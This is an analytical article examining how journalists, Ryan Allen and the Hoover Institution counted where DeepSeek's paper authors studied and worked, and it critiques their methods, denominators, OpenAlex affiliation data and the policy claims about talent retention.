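# Where DeepSeek's researchers trained: what studies of its papers' authors found

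## DeepSeek's author lists and the first counts from biographies

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, builds large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It releases the models publicly, along with technical papers on how it made them. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In 2023 the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put its resources into a new company for AI research, as WIRED recounted in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which builds on V3 and works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1's release sent the US stock market down sharply. The journal *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which Scientific American covered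 in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek publishes no staff directory, but it lists contributors' names on its papers, and journalists and scholars have used those names to work out where its staff studied and worked. For years Chinese students had gone to American universities for advanced degrees, and those who went home took their training with them. If DeepSeek's staff had never left China, studying in America mattered less to Chinese research than it once did.

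They had a claim to test from a July 2024 interview that Liang gave to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The interviewer said that many companies in the field were obsessed with recruiting from overseas, and asked where Liang's people came from. Liang answered that the team behind V2, the model DeepSeek had released that May, "doesn't include anyone returning to China from overseas — they are all local," according to the translation in *Deepseek*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk. He described the team as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral candidates in their fourth or fifth year, and some people a few years out of university.

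In this debate, a returnee is a Chinese person who has studied or worked abroad and come back. The Chinese nickname is *haigui*, "sea turtle". People differ on how long the stay must last. A foreign doctorate qualifies, while a few months as a visiting student may or may not. Liang gave no definition or names, and he was speaking about only one model, before V3 and R1 existed.

### What an author list contains

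The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) ends with a list of contributors by role, with 150 names under research and engineering, 31 under data annotation (labelling and preparing examples for a model to learn from) and 18 under business and compliance. Within each role the names are listed alphabetically by first name, so their order doesn't indicate seniority. An asterisk marks ten people who had already left.

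The three groups add up to 199 entries but only 197 different names. Yanhong Xu appears under both research and data annotation, and Shengfeng Ye under both research and business. The list doesn't show whether each is one person with two jobs or two people who share a name. Several others appear only by initials and surname, such as Z.F. Wu and R.J. Chen, which makes them hard to trace. The list doesn't include anyone's degree, university or nationality.

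*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) groups its contributors differently from the V3 report, separating 18 "core contributors" from everyone else and describing what each of the 18 did. The rest appear in one long list headed "Contributors", without job descriptions. That list includes people such as Bei Feng, whom the V3 report lists as a data annotator, and Dongjie Ji, whom it lists under business and compliance. Anyone who treats the whole R1 list as a list of researchers therefore counts annotators and office staff too.

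An author list also records a team at only one point in time. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later model, lists two of R1's 18 core contributors, Daya Guo and Haowei Zhang, as departed.

Finding out where an author trained requires sources beyond the author list. One source is biographical information on personal websites, LinkedIn pages and university announcements. Another is the affiliations on the person's earlier publications. An affiliation is the institution printed beside an author's name, and it shows where the person was working or studying when the paper came out, not where they earned a degree. A visiting student can list a university without graduating from it, and someone who published nothing as a student has no affiliation from that time.

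### Named examples from the V3 team

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, looked into the V3 authors' backgrounds soon after the model came out. For *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, Jiang drew on the names in the V3 report, career websites, interviews with former employees and Chinese media reports. The Korea Times carried a fuller text under the same title.

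Jiang reported 150 Chinese researchers and engineers plus 31 "data automation" researchers. These numbers match DeepSeek's list, but Jiang mistakenly wrote "automation" instead of "annotation" and left out the 18 business staff. Jiang also added the word "Chinese."

Six researchers get a university in the article:

- Gao Huazuo took a physics degree at Peking University in 2017.
- Zeng Wangding began a master's at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2021.
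- Guo Daya finished a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in 2023.
- Zhu Qihao and Dai Damai had recently earned doctorates at Peking University.
- Luo Fuli, who had already left DeepSeek, holds a master's from Peking University.

Liang studied at Zhejiang University. Gao and Zeng have short résumés, but DeepSeek singled them out for key innovations in multi-head latent attention, a design that cuts the memory a model needs while it runs.

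Every university mentioned in the article is in China. But these are six examples out of 150 people, and Jiang gave no percentage by place of study. The examples can't be used to estimate one, especially since a reporter chose them for being prominent or already covered by Chinese media.

Three other early articles made broader claims without giving a count or a method. WIRED described the young researchers as almost entirely educated in China. In Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney called the founding team and core technical members "almost entirely products of China's domestic higher education system". The Chinese-language Xinmin Weekly (2025) wrote that nearly the whole staff had studied and gained their experience in China. The three articles are also not independent of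 one another, since Zhang is the expert WIRED quoted on the young researchers' patriotism, and Times Higher Education repeated Liang's remark about the V2 team.

Xinmin Weekly reported that DeepSeek had an unwritten rule against hiring anyone with more than eight years of work experience, and wanted something exceptional from anyone with more than five. This may help explain the pattern, because such a rule would exclude most people with long careers at American companies, though not someone who had just finished an American doctorate.

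### The degrees of 31 authors

Ryan Allen, a scholar of international education at Soka University of America, made the early count with the clearest method. He posted a name-by-name list online, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, and then explained his method in a journal essay, *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025). He narrowed the more than 200 names on DeepSeek's papers to 31, keeping only the core contributors and the people the papers marked as having left. He then searched for each one on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), LinkedIn, Google Scholar, personal pages and Twitter.

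He found educational information for 22 of the 31. His list covers the R1 paper and two papers on models that handle images, DeepSeek-VL2 and Janus-Pro. A recount by group follows. Like Allen's count, it includes Hong Kong in China.

| Group in Allen's list | People | Education found | With a degree from outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 core contributors | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| R1 contributors who had left | 6 | 3 | 0 |
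| DeepSeek-VL2 authors | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Janus-Pro author not listed above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 22 | 2 |

All 12 of the R1 core contributors whom Allen could trace had studied in China. Four took their latest degree at Peking University and two at Tsinghua University; the other six attended six different institutions. Allen wrote that all 12 were in China from their undergraduate days through graduate school, but his list has complete records for only nine. He gives only a graduate degree for Qihao Zhu and Zhuoshu Li, and notes that Peiyi Wang's earlier degree, from Tianjin University, is unclear.

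The treatment of Hong Kong affects only one person in the count, Junxiao Song, who proposed group relative policy optimization, the training method behind R1. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Song took his first degree at Zhejiang University and his doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. His supervisor confirmed the connection in a blog post, *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek* (Palomar, 2025). Hong Kong is Chinese territory, but it has its own university system and its universities teach largely in English. For training in mainland China alone, the figure is 11 of 12.

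The exceptions are outside the core group. Xingchao Liu earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. Zizheng Pan earned one at Monash University in Australia and appears to have been an intern at the American chip company NVIDIA. Zijun Liu, one of the people who had left, earned a doctorate at Tsinghua but spent time at Stanford University as a visiting student. Allen left that visit out of his table because it did not lead to a degree. His list therefore contains only one American degree, so his concluding remark that "a few" members had degrees from the US overstates the number. The journal essay also credits Pan at one point with a degree from an American public university, apparently through confusion with Xingchao Liu, since the same paragraph has already said that Pan's doctorate was from Monash.

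Allen discusses Pan and Xingchao Liu as VL2 authors, but the V3 report also lists them in its research and engineering group, and the R1 paper lists them in its block of contributors. Everyone Allen traced on R1's core team studied in China, but the broader claim that everyone behind R1 did is wrong. Neither Jiang nor Allen tested Liang's claim about V2 as he made it, because neither worked from the V2 paper's author list.

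Among the 22 people with known education, 20 (91 percent) have only Chinese degrees on record. Counting the other nine, the share would be 65 percent (20 of 31) if all of them had studied abroad and 94 percent (29 of 31) if none had. The low end is unlikely. Allen found affiliations with Chinese universities, though no degrees, for two of the nine, Dejian Yang and Kai Hu, and he found no sign of study abroad for the other seven. Still, the range is wide for a claim that reporters usually made without qualification.

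Guo and colleagues' description of who did what on R1 shows that four of the six core contributors Allen could not trace, Xiao Bi, Shirong Ma, Xiaokang Zhang and Ziyi Gao, helped to build the software that ran the training. The other two, Dejian Yang and Z.F. Wu, worked on programming tasks. The 12 he did trace include Song, as well as Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, who jointly led the work on R1's experimental forerunner. Engineers who build infrastructure probably publish less than people who invent algorithms, and so leave fewer traces online. Allen's result is therefore firmer for the people who developed R1's main ideas than for those who made the system run.

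### Supervisors and an American laboratory in China

A researcher with a degree from Peking University may still have had a supervisor who trained in the United States or elsewhere in the West. Allen expected to find this at DeepSeek. He collected the names of 13 academics and industry researchers whom DeepSeek's researchers listed as supervisors or said they had worked with in graduate school, and looked up where those 13 had studied.

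His guess was mostly wrong. Eight of the 13 have degrees only from Chinese institutions. The other five earned doctorates abroad, three of them in the United States: Baining Guo at Cornell, Qiang Liu at the University of California, Irvine, and Hao Su at Stanford (his second doctorate, after one in Beijing). Yingfei Xiong earned his at the University of Tokyo and Shenghua Gao at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The sample is small and depends on who chose to name a supervisor, and Allen calls it "by no means exhaustive".

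Four of the 13 worked for Microsoft, which complicates the idea of purely domestic training more than the supervisors' degrees do. Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research laboratory in China, takes on interns from Chinese universities and supervises doctoral students jointly with them. Asia Times traced several of DeepSeek's people to it. Yu Wu, an R1 core contributor, was an intern there from 2013 to 2019, wrote his doctorate at Beihang University under the laboratory's Ming Zhou, and joined the staff in 2019. Daya Guo also had Zhou as a supervisor during his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University, and two other Microsoft researchers mentored him between 2017 and 2023. Zhenda Xie, the Janus-Pro author in Allen's list, was an intern at the laboratory while Baining Guo supervised his doctorate at Tsinghua. Two more core contributors, Zhibin Gou and Zhihong Shao, wrote papers with a Microsoft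 researcher, which is a weaker tie because co-authors don't necessarily train each other.

The article has errors, including a count of 16 core contributors where the R1 paper lists 18. But Allen's list also includes Guo's joint doctoral programme and Xie's internship. Allen's table of supervisors omits Ming Zhou, though, so it understates Microsoft's part in training the R1 team.

Allen points out that an intern at Microsoft Research Asia need never visit the United States. Guo earned his degrees only in China, but he also spent years learning research from Microsoft employees at a laboratory Microsoft paid for. His degrees are the relevant fact for questions about American universities or student visas, but a tally of degrees misses his years with Microsoft, which matter more for understanding how American research know-how reached DeepSeek. That channel may have narrowed since then. Asia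 Times cited reports that in early 2023 the laboratory stopped taking interns from eight Chinese universities over concerns about links to the Chinese military.

Allen ended his essay by calling for studies that used publication records to cover more people. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did such a study of 223 authors of five DeepSeek papers. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published their study and extended it in a 2026 update to 356 authors of seven papers.

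## The Hoover Institution's count of researchers with only Chinese affiliations

Allen searched for biographies and found the educational backgrounds of 22 people. Zegart and Johnston wanted to cover nearly everyone on DeepSeek's papers, so they used publication records, which software can collect in bulk. They found that 111 of the 201 authors with usable records (55.2 percent) listed only Chinese institutions on their publications.

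### From five papers to 201 people

The study starts from five DeepSeek papers.

| Paper | Date | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 200 or 201 |

The R1 figure is uncertain because the author list in the paper differs from the one on arXiv, the public server where DeepSeek posted the paper. Nine names appear on only one of the two lists. Zegart and Johnston combined the lists and give the total as 200 in one place and 201 in another.

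The Hoover study wrongly describes its five papers as all of DeepSeek's openly available research. It omits the DeepSeek-VL2 and Janus-Pro papers that Allen used, so it doesn't count researchers named only on those papers.

The study counted 223 different people across the five lists, but the true number is probably 222. Its breakdown of authors by number of papers adds up to 222, and so do the 211 people it found in the database and the 11 it did not. The difference doesn't affect the findings, but it helps explain a conflict between two published percentages, discussed below.

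Zegart and Johnston call everyone in the pool a researcher, although it includes annotators and office staff (47 of V3's 197 authors). They don't separately report the share of technical staff with only Chinese affiliations.

In February 2025, the Hoover team looked up the names in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly publications. Eleven people had no profile, and another ten had profiles that listed no institution, which left 201 people with known affiliations. The ten without a listed institution averaged only 4.4 publications each, and the study suggests that they were junior staff. The team then used Python scripts to collect each person's affiliations, from records going back as far as 1989, and map their moves between countries.

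### How OpenAlex turns papers into a career

OpenAlex, a database run by the nonprofit OurResearch, collects details of publications from sources such as Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and from servers such as arXiv. *OpenAlex* (2022), the paper that introduced the database, put its size at about 209 million works, with some 50,000 more added each day. By November 2025 the database held 271.3 million, according to *OpenAlex* (2025), a later description of its features.

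The software builds a record of each author's career from these details in stages. It matches the affiliation printed beside an author's name to an institution's record, which includes a country. OpenAlex's documentation page *Authorship object* gives the example of "Scholarly Communications Lab, Simon Fraser University, Vancouver, Canada", which is matched to Simon Fraser University.

To match papers to people, the software also groups the different forms of a name that seem to belong to one person into a single author profile. According to OpenAlex's *Author object*, the profile lists every institution that appears on that person's papers, with the years in which it appears. The person's "last known" institution is the one on their most recent paper.

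Suppose a doctoral student publishes from Peking University in 2019, Stanford in 2020 and Peking University again in 2021. Her record will show China, then one year in the United States, then China again. Another student who takes a master's degree in London but publishes nothing while there will have no British affiliation. If his later papers all come from Beijing, he will count as China-only.

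Zegart and Johnston found that more than half of the researchers had never published from an institution outside China. Their claim that these researchers "never left China for schooling or work" goes beyond that evidence.

The right profile can also be hard to find, because a search for a common name can return several. OpenAlex's user guide, *Key concepts*, advises comparing institutions and publication counts to pick the right one. The Hoover study doesn't explain how profiles were chosen. A wrong choice, or a profile that mistakenly combines two people, can attribute someone else's publications and affiliations to a DeepSeek author.

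### What "not only China" means

The 201 people divide into three groups.

| Recorded affiliations | People | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in China | 111 | 55.2% |
| At least one in the United States | 49 | 24.4% |
| At least one outside China, but none in the United States | 41 | 20.4% |

Ninety people, or 45 percent, had some affiliation outside China, but only 49 of them had one in the United States, so the full 45 percent can't be counted as trained there. Yuduan Wang, for example, is listed with the National University of Singapore, and Y.Q. Wang with Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz in Germany. Not all of the 49 have American degrees either, since a single paper with an American address is enough to put someone in that group.

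When Zegart and Johnston describe individual careers, they treat Hong Kong and Taiwan as separate from China. If their scripts did the same throughout, someone who moved from Zhejiang University to a Hong Kong university would not be among the 111, though Allen would have counted that person as trained in China. The two studies' percentages (91 percent for Allen, 55 percent for Hoover) would then reflect different definitions of China as well as the difference between counting degrees and counting affiliations.

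Of the 201 researchers, 171 had their latest affiliation in China and 15 in the United States. The other 15 had theirs in several other countries, including Australia, Canada, Britain and Singapore.

### Why one figure appears as both 89 and 98 percent

Zegart and Johnston also counted the authors who had at least one Chinese affiliation, past or present. They reported two different percentages for this group: 98 percent in the full study, dated April 2025, and 89 percent in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, a brief published in May 2025.

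Both percentages describe the same number of people. The Asia Business Daily's *Hoover Institution at Stanford Analyzes 201 Researchers*, a news report on the study, has 197 people beside the figure of 89 percent. The full study has the same 197 beside 98 percent. Only the denominator can account for the difference:

- 197 of 222 is 88.7 percent, which rounds to 89.
- 197 of 201 is 98.0 percent.

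Dividing by 223, the study's stated total, gives 88.3 percent, which rounds to 88, so the 89 percent figure almost certainly came from dividing by 222.

The 98 percent figure is the better one. The 89 percent figure divides by 222, which includes 21 people whose affiliations are unknown, and so treats all of them as having no link to China. The brief printed 89 percent directly after "111 of the 201", so a reader would naturally conclude that about 22 of the 201 had no Chinese affiliation, when the real number is four. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* gave a third figure, 93 percent, by dividing the 197 by the 211 people with profiles.

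These percentages are not much evidence of where the researchers trained. Everyone in the pool worked on papers from a company in Hangzhou, so nearly all of them should have some Chinese affiliation. Surprisingly, four have none. OpenAlex evidently did not record DeepSeek itself as an affiliation for those four, so a profile can omit even the job that put someone in the study.

### The leading institutions

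The authors had links to 499 institutions, and 368 of those (74 percent) were in China. Most were universities and research institutes, and only 17 were companies.

The leading institution depends on whether affiliated institutions are counted. By direct affiliation, Peking University leads with 20 people, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 18, Tsinghua University with 16, and Sun Yat-sen University and Nanjing University with ten each. The Academy is a national organisation with many research institutes, each of which has its own OpenAlex record linked to the Academy as its parent. When Zegart and Johnston included the Academy's 153 affiliated institutions, its total rose to 53, about a quarter of the 211 authors with profiles. Peking University's total rose only to 21 when its affiliated institutions were included.

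Both counts are legitimate, because an author who worked at one of the Academy's institutes did work for the Academy, even if the database lists the paper under the institute's name. But the larger number is weak support for the study's description of the Academy as the "strategic center of gravity" behind DeepSeek. The Academy's network is so large, with more than 840,000 publications, that it would be well represented in almost any large group of Chinese scientists. The study has no comparison group, such as authors at another Chinese AI company, to show whether 53 is unusually high.

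The direct count fits better with what Allen found by looking up degrees. Peking University was also the most common place of study among the R1 core contributors he could trace.

### The Key Team

Zegart and Johnston called the 31 people credited on all five papers the "Key Team," a term DeepSeek doesn't use. The group includes Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, and Luo Fuli, who had left by the time V3 came out.

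One paper largely determines who is in the Key Team, because members must be on all five papers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which describes a model for programming, has only 39 authors, and about four-fifths of them are in the Key Team. A long-serving engineer who worked on every general-purpose model but not on the programming model would not qualify. Only eight of the 18 people whom DeepSeek named as core contributors to R1 are in the Key Team.

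OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of the 31. Of those, 14 people, or 50 percent, had only ever had affiliations in China, compared with 55 percent of the whole pool. In a group this small, that gap is one or two people.

Zegart and Johnston also used citations to dispute the idea that DeepSeek's staff were untested graduates. The median member of the Key Team had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. But this compares a select group at DeepSeek with everyone on OpenAI's list, and the median for DeepSeek's whole pool was 249. That pool had a slightly higher median h-index than OpenAI's group, 7 compared with 6. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h publications with at least h citations each. The two groups look broadly similar, which is still evidence against the idea that DeepSeek's staff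 were beginners, provided the profiles belong to the right people.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to two more papers, on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Author pool | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| China-only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
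| Key Team members who are China-only | 14 of the 28 with data | 10 of 31 |

In the update, more than half of the authors with known affiliations still had only Chinese ones. Of the other 126, 46 had no American affiliation, so here too a foreign affiliation was not always an American one.

The drop of 1.7 percentage points between the two columns is too small to show that DeepSeek is becoming more international. Five more people in the China-only group would have erased it.

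The two figures also cover overlapping groups. The pool is cumulative, so someone who worked on the first paper in 2024 and then left can count in both years, and the update doesn't describe DeepSeek's staff in 2026. Subtracting one year's figures from the other's doesn't give the newcomers' share either, because Hoover adopted what it calls "a stricter inclusion criterion" in 2026, and some people in the first count may have dropped out of the second. The China-only group grew by 34 and the group with known affiliations by 70, but that doesn't establish that about half of the newcomers were China-only.

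The 2026 records also cover less of the pool. Only 76 percent of authors had known affiliations, down from about 90 percent in 2025, so the affiliations of 85 people are unknown. If those 85 are mostly recent graduates who have published little, their backgrounds could differ from everyone else's.

OpenAlex's methods can also affect the result. According to its *Authors Overview*, the affiliation list in a profile now covers only about the last ten years, and anyone who wants the full history has to assemble it from individual papers. The 2025 study covered a longer period, since it describes one author with American affiliations from 2007. A count that relied on the shortened list would miss earlier stays abroad and make the China-only share look higher.

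The Key Team figures are the clearest sign that the records changed between the two studies. The Hoover Institution reports that 31 people appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven is also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people as before. Yet the number with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 in the 2025 study to 10 a year later, so at least four people had gained a foreign affiliation in the data. Some may have moved abroad or published with a foreign institution. For others, OpenAlex may have added older papers to the profile, correctly or not, or Hoover may have picked a different profile. The update also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, but the 2025 study gave 501, so Hoover seems to have recalculated at least some of its earlier figures.

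## Researchers with time in the United States

About a quarter of the DeepSeek authors whom Hoover could trace, 49 of 201, had published at least once from an American institution. Zegart and Johnston base half of their policy argument on these people, who in their view learned from American institutions and then took that knowledge back to China. But Zegart and Johnston had to infer from publication records how long each person stayed, in what order they moved and whether they went home.

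### Length of stay

Zegart and Johnston sorted the 49 researchers with US affiliations by how many years they had been affiliated. Thirty-one (63 percent) had one year, nine had two to four, and nine had five or more. In its 2026 update, the Hoover Institution found a larger US-affiliated group, with about the same share of long stays.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| US-affiliated researchers | 49 | 80 |
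| Share of authors with known affiliations | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| With five or more years of US affiliation | 9 (18%) | 13 (16%) |

In their 2025 summary, Zegart and Johnston wrote that 63 percent of the group "spent just one year in the United States before returning to China". Zegart repeated the point that July on a Hoover Institution podcast.

However, at least three of the 31 researchers with one year in the United States still had an American affiliation. Fifteen of the 49 had an American institution as their latest affiliation, and only three of those 15 had five or more years in the country. The other 12 were therefore among the 40 people with shorter records, only nine of whom had two to four years.

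OpenAlex also takes the years of affiliation from publication dates, so they may not match the years a researcher lived in the United States. A student who spent five years on an American doctorate but published in only one of them has one year of affiliation. So does a student from Beijing who visited for three months and wrote one paper, or a researcher who never moved but gave an American partner institution as a second address. Papers often come out after their authors have left, which can put the affiliation in the wrong year.

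Eight Key Team members have a US affiliation, including Qihao Zhu and Peiyi Wang. Zegart and Johnston list Zhu with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, although his doctorate is from Peking University. They list Wang with Boston College, and Allen counted Wang among those who had studied in China.

The 49 had links to 65 American institutions in 26 states, and no institution had more than three of them. Zegart said on the podcast that she had expected them to cluster in the computer science departments of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, but some were in medical or bioengineering programmes. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, thought this might reflect Liang's strategy of hiring from different fields. Or some of the profiles may include papers by other people with the same names.

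Between the two studies, the US-affiliated share rose by 5.1 percentage points, while the China-only share fell by 1.7. The rest of the rise matches a fall in the share who had been abroad but had no American affiliation, from 20.4 percent (41 of 201) to 17.0 percent (46 of 271). Most of the increase therefore doesn't reflect a drop in the share of DeepSeek's authors who had stayed in China.

### Career paths

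Zegart and Johnston also put each person's affiliations in order of date and grouped the resulting paths.

| Path in the publication record | People | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Began in China, went abroad (including to the US), returned to China | 19 | 39% |
| Began in the US, ended in China | 11 | 22% |
| Went from China to the US and stayed | 7 | 14% |
| Moved between China and the US more than once | 6 | 12% |
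| Began in the US, went elsewhere, ended in the US | 2 | 4% |
| Other paths | 4 | 8% |

A path begins with a person's first recorded publication, which may come well after their first degree. Someone who earned a bachelor's degree in Shanghai, published nothing there, completed a doctorate in California and then returned to China would appear to have started in the United States. The 11 people in that row may therefore include Chinese students who took the familiar route of going to the United States for graduate school and coming back.

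Zegart and Johnston stress that only seven people, 14 percent, went from China to the United States and stayed. That figure excludes others whose latest affiliation was American, including four of the six who had moved back and forth and the two who began and ended in the United States. In all, 15 of the 49 (31 percent) were last recorded in the United States. That leaves at most 34 (69 percent) who could have been in China, which matches the "nearly 70%" in the study's summary.

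Even the count of seven researchers who stayed in the United States is uncertain. Zegart and Johnston include Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, but both belong to the Key Team, whose members appear on all five DeepSeek papers, the last from January 2025. They seem unlikely to have settled in the United States while doing that work. Each researcher's latest affiliation comes from a single paper, so one error can put someone in the wrong country.

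For 2026 the Hoover Institution reports that 70.3 percent of "internationally mobile contributors" ended up in China, but its summary doesn't give the number of people behind the percentage. The two obvious groups don't fit:

- Among the 80 people with a US affiliation, 56 would be 70.0 percent and 57 would be 71.3 percent.
- Among the 126 people with any affiliation outside China, 88 would be 69.8 percent and 89 would be 70.6 percent.

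Hoover may have left out people whose moves it could not classify. For example, 83 of 118 and 78 of 111 both give 70.3 percent, so the percentage alone doesn't show which group Hoover used. It also isn't directly comparable with the "nearly 70%" from 2025, which covers only people with American affiliations. The closest 2025 equivalent for everyone with a foreign affiliation is 60 of 90, or 67 percent.

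### Why the US-affiliated researchers have more citations

In both years the researchers with American affiliations were the most cited group. In 2025 they averaged about 2,200 citations each (2,168 in the study's text, 2,200 in its table), compared with 1,059 for the whole pool. In 2026 they averaged 4,108.

The mean is the total divided by the number of people, so a few heavily cited researchers can raise it a lot. The median is the figure for the person in the middle. If five researchers have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 9,000 citations, the mean is 2,000 and the median is 300. The median for the 49 was 565, about a quarter of their mean. The nine people with five or more years in the United States averaged 4,541 citations and held 38 percent of the group's total. One of the nine is Zhenda Xie, whose profile lists eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics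 society. However, other accounts place DeepSeek's Xie at Tsinghua and Microsoft Research Asia.

The median US-affiliated researcher had 565 citations, more than twice the 249 for the whole pool, so a few highly cited researchers can't explain the whole gap. But the gap doesn't show that time in the United States made these researchers better. They had also published more, with a median of 57 publications against 24 for the whole pool. People who publish more collect more citations and have more chances to list a US affiliation on at least one paper. Older researchers have also had more time to accumulate citations and a US affiliation.

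The rise to 4,108 in 2026 is even weaker evidence about American training. The median for DeepSeek's whole pool also rose, from 249 to 681, and Hoover attributes the increase partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. When someone cites the R1 paper, each of its roughly 200 authors can gain a citation, wherever they trained.

The gap between mean and median citations was even wider for the OpenAI o1 system card's authors, at 4,403 and 338. On the podcast, Zegart concluded from this comparison that DeepSeek relied on fewer superstars and that its "average bench was better". The data fit the first point but not the second, because OpenAI's median was higher than the median for DeepSeek's whole pool.

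### The policy argument

Zegart and Johnston call knowledge "the ultimate portable weapon", a source of national power that people carry in their heads. If they are right, American limits on exports of advanced chips can't stop the most important transfers. They describe American institutions as stepping stones where researchers gain skills, contacts and credentials that they then take to China. They add that no single university could see the scale of the exchange because the 49 researchers were spread so widely.

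The 2026 update divides the argument into two problems. The first, retention, is that American institutions train people who then leave. The second, independence, is that China is increasingly able to produce leading AI researchers who never spend time in the United States. In their May 2025 brief, Zegart and Johnston urged policymakers to compete harder to attract and keep the best AI researchers and to strengthen American science and mathematics education.

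Calling this a retention problem makes sense only if the United States had a real chance to keep these researchers. A doctoral student from Peking University who visits an American laboratory for six months is expected to go home and finish the degree. Many of the 31 one-year records could be visits like that, and Zegart and Johnston have no separate count of people who completed an American degree or looked for an American job.

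A more serious problem is that the studies drew their researchers only from DeepSeek's papers, so they can't be used to measure how many American-trained Chinese researchers return to China. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers finish doctorates in the United States, 90 stay to work at places like Google or Stanford, and ten go home, two of whom join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's papers alone would miss the 90 who stayed and find only the two who joined DeepSeek, giving a return rate of 100 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

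The 2025 figures are close to what this selection effect would predict in a group of people who had all worked on a Chinese company's papers. If 33 or 34 of the 49 US-affiliated researchers (67 to 69 percent) were last recorded in China, then so were 26 or 27 of the 41 who had been abroad only in other countries (63 to 66 percent). The United States seems to have retained researchers at about the same rate as other countries did.

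Selection also weakens Hoover's finding that the length of a stay didn't predict whether people returned. In the 2025 data, three of the nine long-stay researchers (33 percent) were last recorded in the United States, compared with 12 of the other 40 (30 percent). Long stays may well make people more likely to settle in America, but a study of DeepSeek misses most of those who settle for good. Nine people are also too few to show anything but a very large difference.

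### Following researchers forward from the United States

A fair test of how many Chinese researchers stay in America starts with those already there and checks where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They tracked 100 researchers who had undergraduate degrees from China, worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

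The sample is small and covers only authors at a selective conference, who probably had better American job offers than most. It also misses anyone who had gone home before 2019. Still, 87 percent is so far from the DeepSeek figures that the retention argument can't be based on DeepSeek's author lists.

Even a low return rate can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Across the sciences, the number of researchers returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). More than half of all the returnees over that period came from the United States, but these counts don't show what share of Chinese scientists in America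 left.

Zegart and Johnston don't discuss the selection problem in the 2025 study. When describing people who moved back and forth, they acknowledge that it is hard to know anyone's intentions or long-term plans from affiliations alone. On the podcast, Zegart said she didn't know whether the spread across 65 institutions was deliberate. In the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report*, published in September 2026, they assess how well the whole country develops, attracts and retains people in science and engineering, and warn that its advantages over China are narrowing rapidly.

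The independence argument has better support from outside DeepSeek. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of those with first degrees from China, 69 percent were working in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. That group includes people who never left, so 69 percent isn't a return rate. Ma and Yang attribute the increase to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The earlier survey used a much smaller sample, so the size of the increase is less certain.

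From the same data, Ma and Yang calculated that the United States had still gained a net 2,145 researchers, while China had lost a net 1,729. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees had risen by four percentage points since 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that the United States was keeping most of the Chinese researchers it had, while a growing share of new ones seemed to be staying in China from the start.

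## How missing data, mistaken identity and the choice of company affect the figures

Zegart and Johnston calculated their percentages only from people whose affiliations they knew. They had no affiliations for 22 of the 223 authors in 2025 and 85 of the 356 in 2026. If none of the 22 was China-only, the China-only share of the whole 2025 pool was 49.8 percent (111 of 223). If all of them were, it was 59.6 percent (133 of 223). The same calculation gives a range for each of the main figures.

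| | Among authors with known affiliations | Possible range for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| China-only, 2025 | 55.2% | 49.8% to 59.6% |
| China-only, 2026 | 53.5% | 40.7% to 64.6% |
| Any US affiliation, 2025 | 24.4% | 22.0% to 31.8% |
| Any US affiliation, 2026 | 29.5% | 22.5% to 46.3% |

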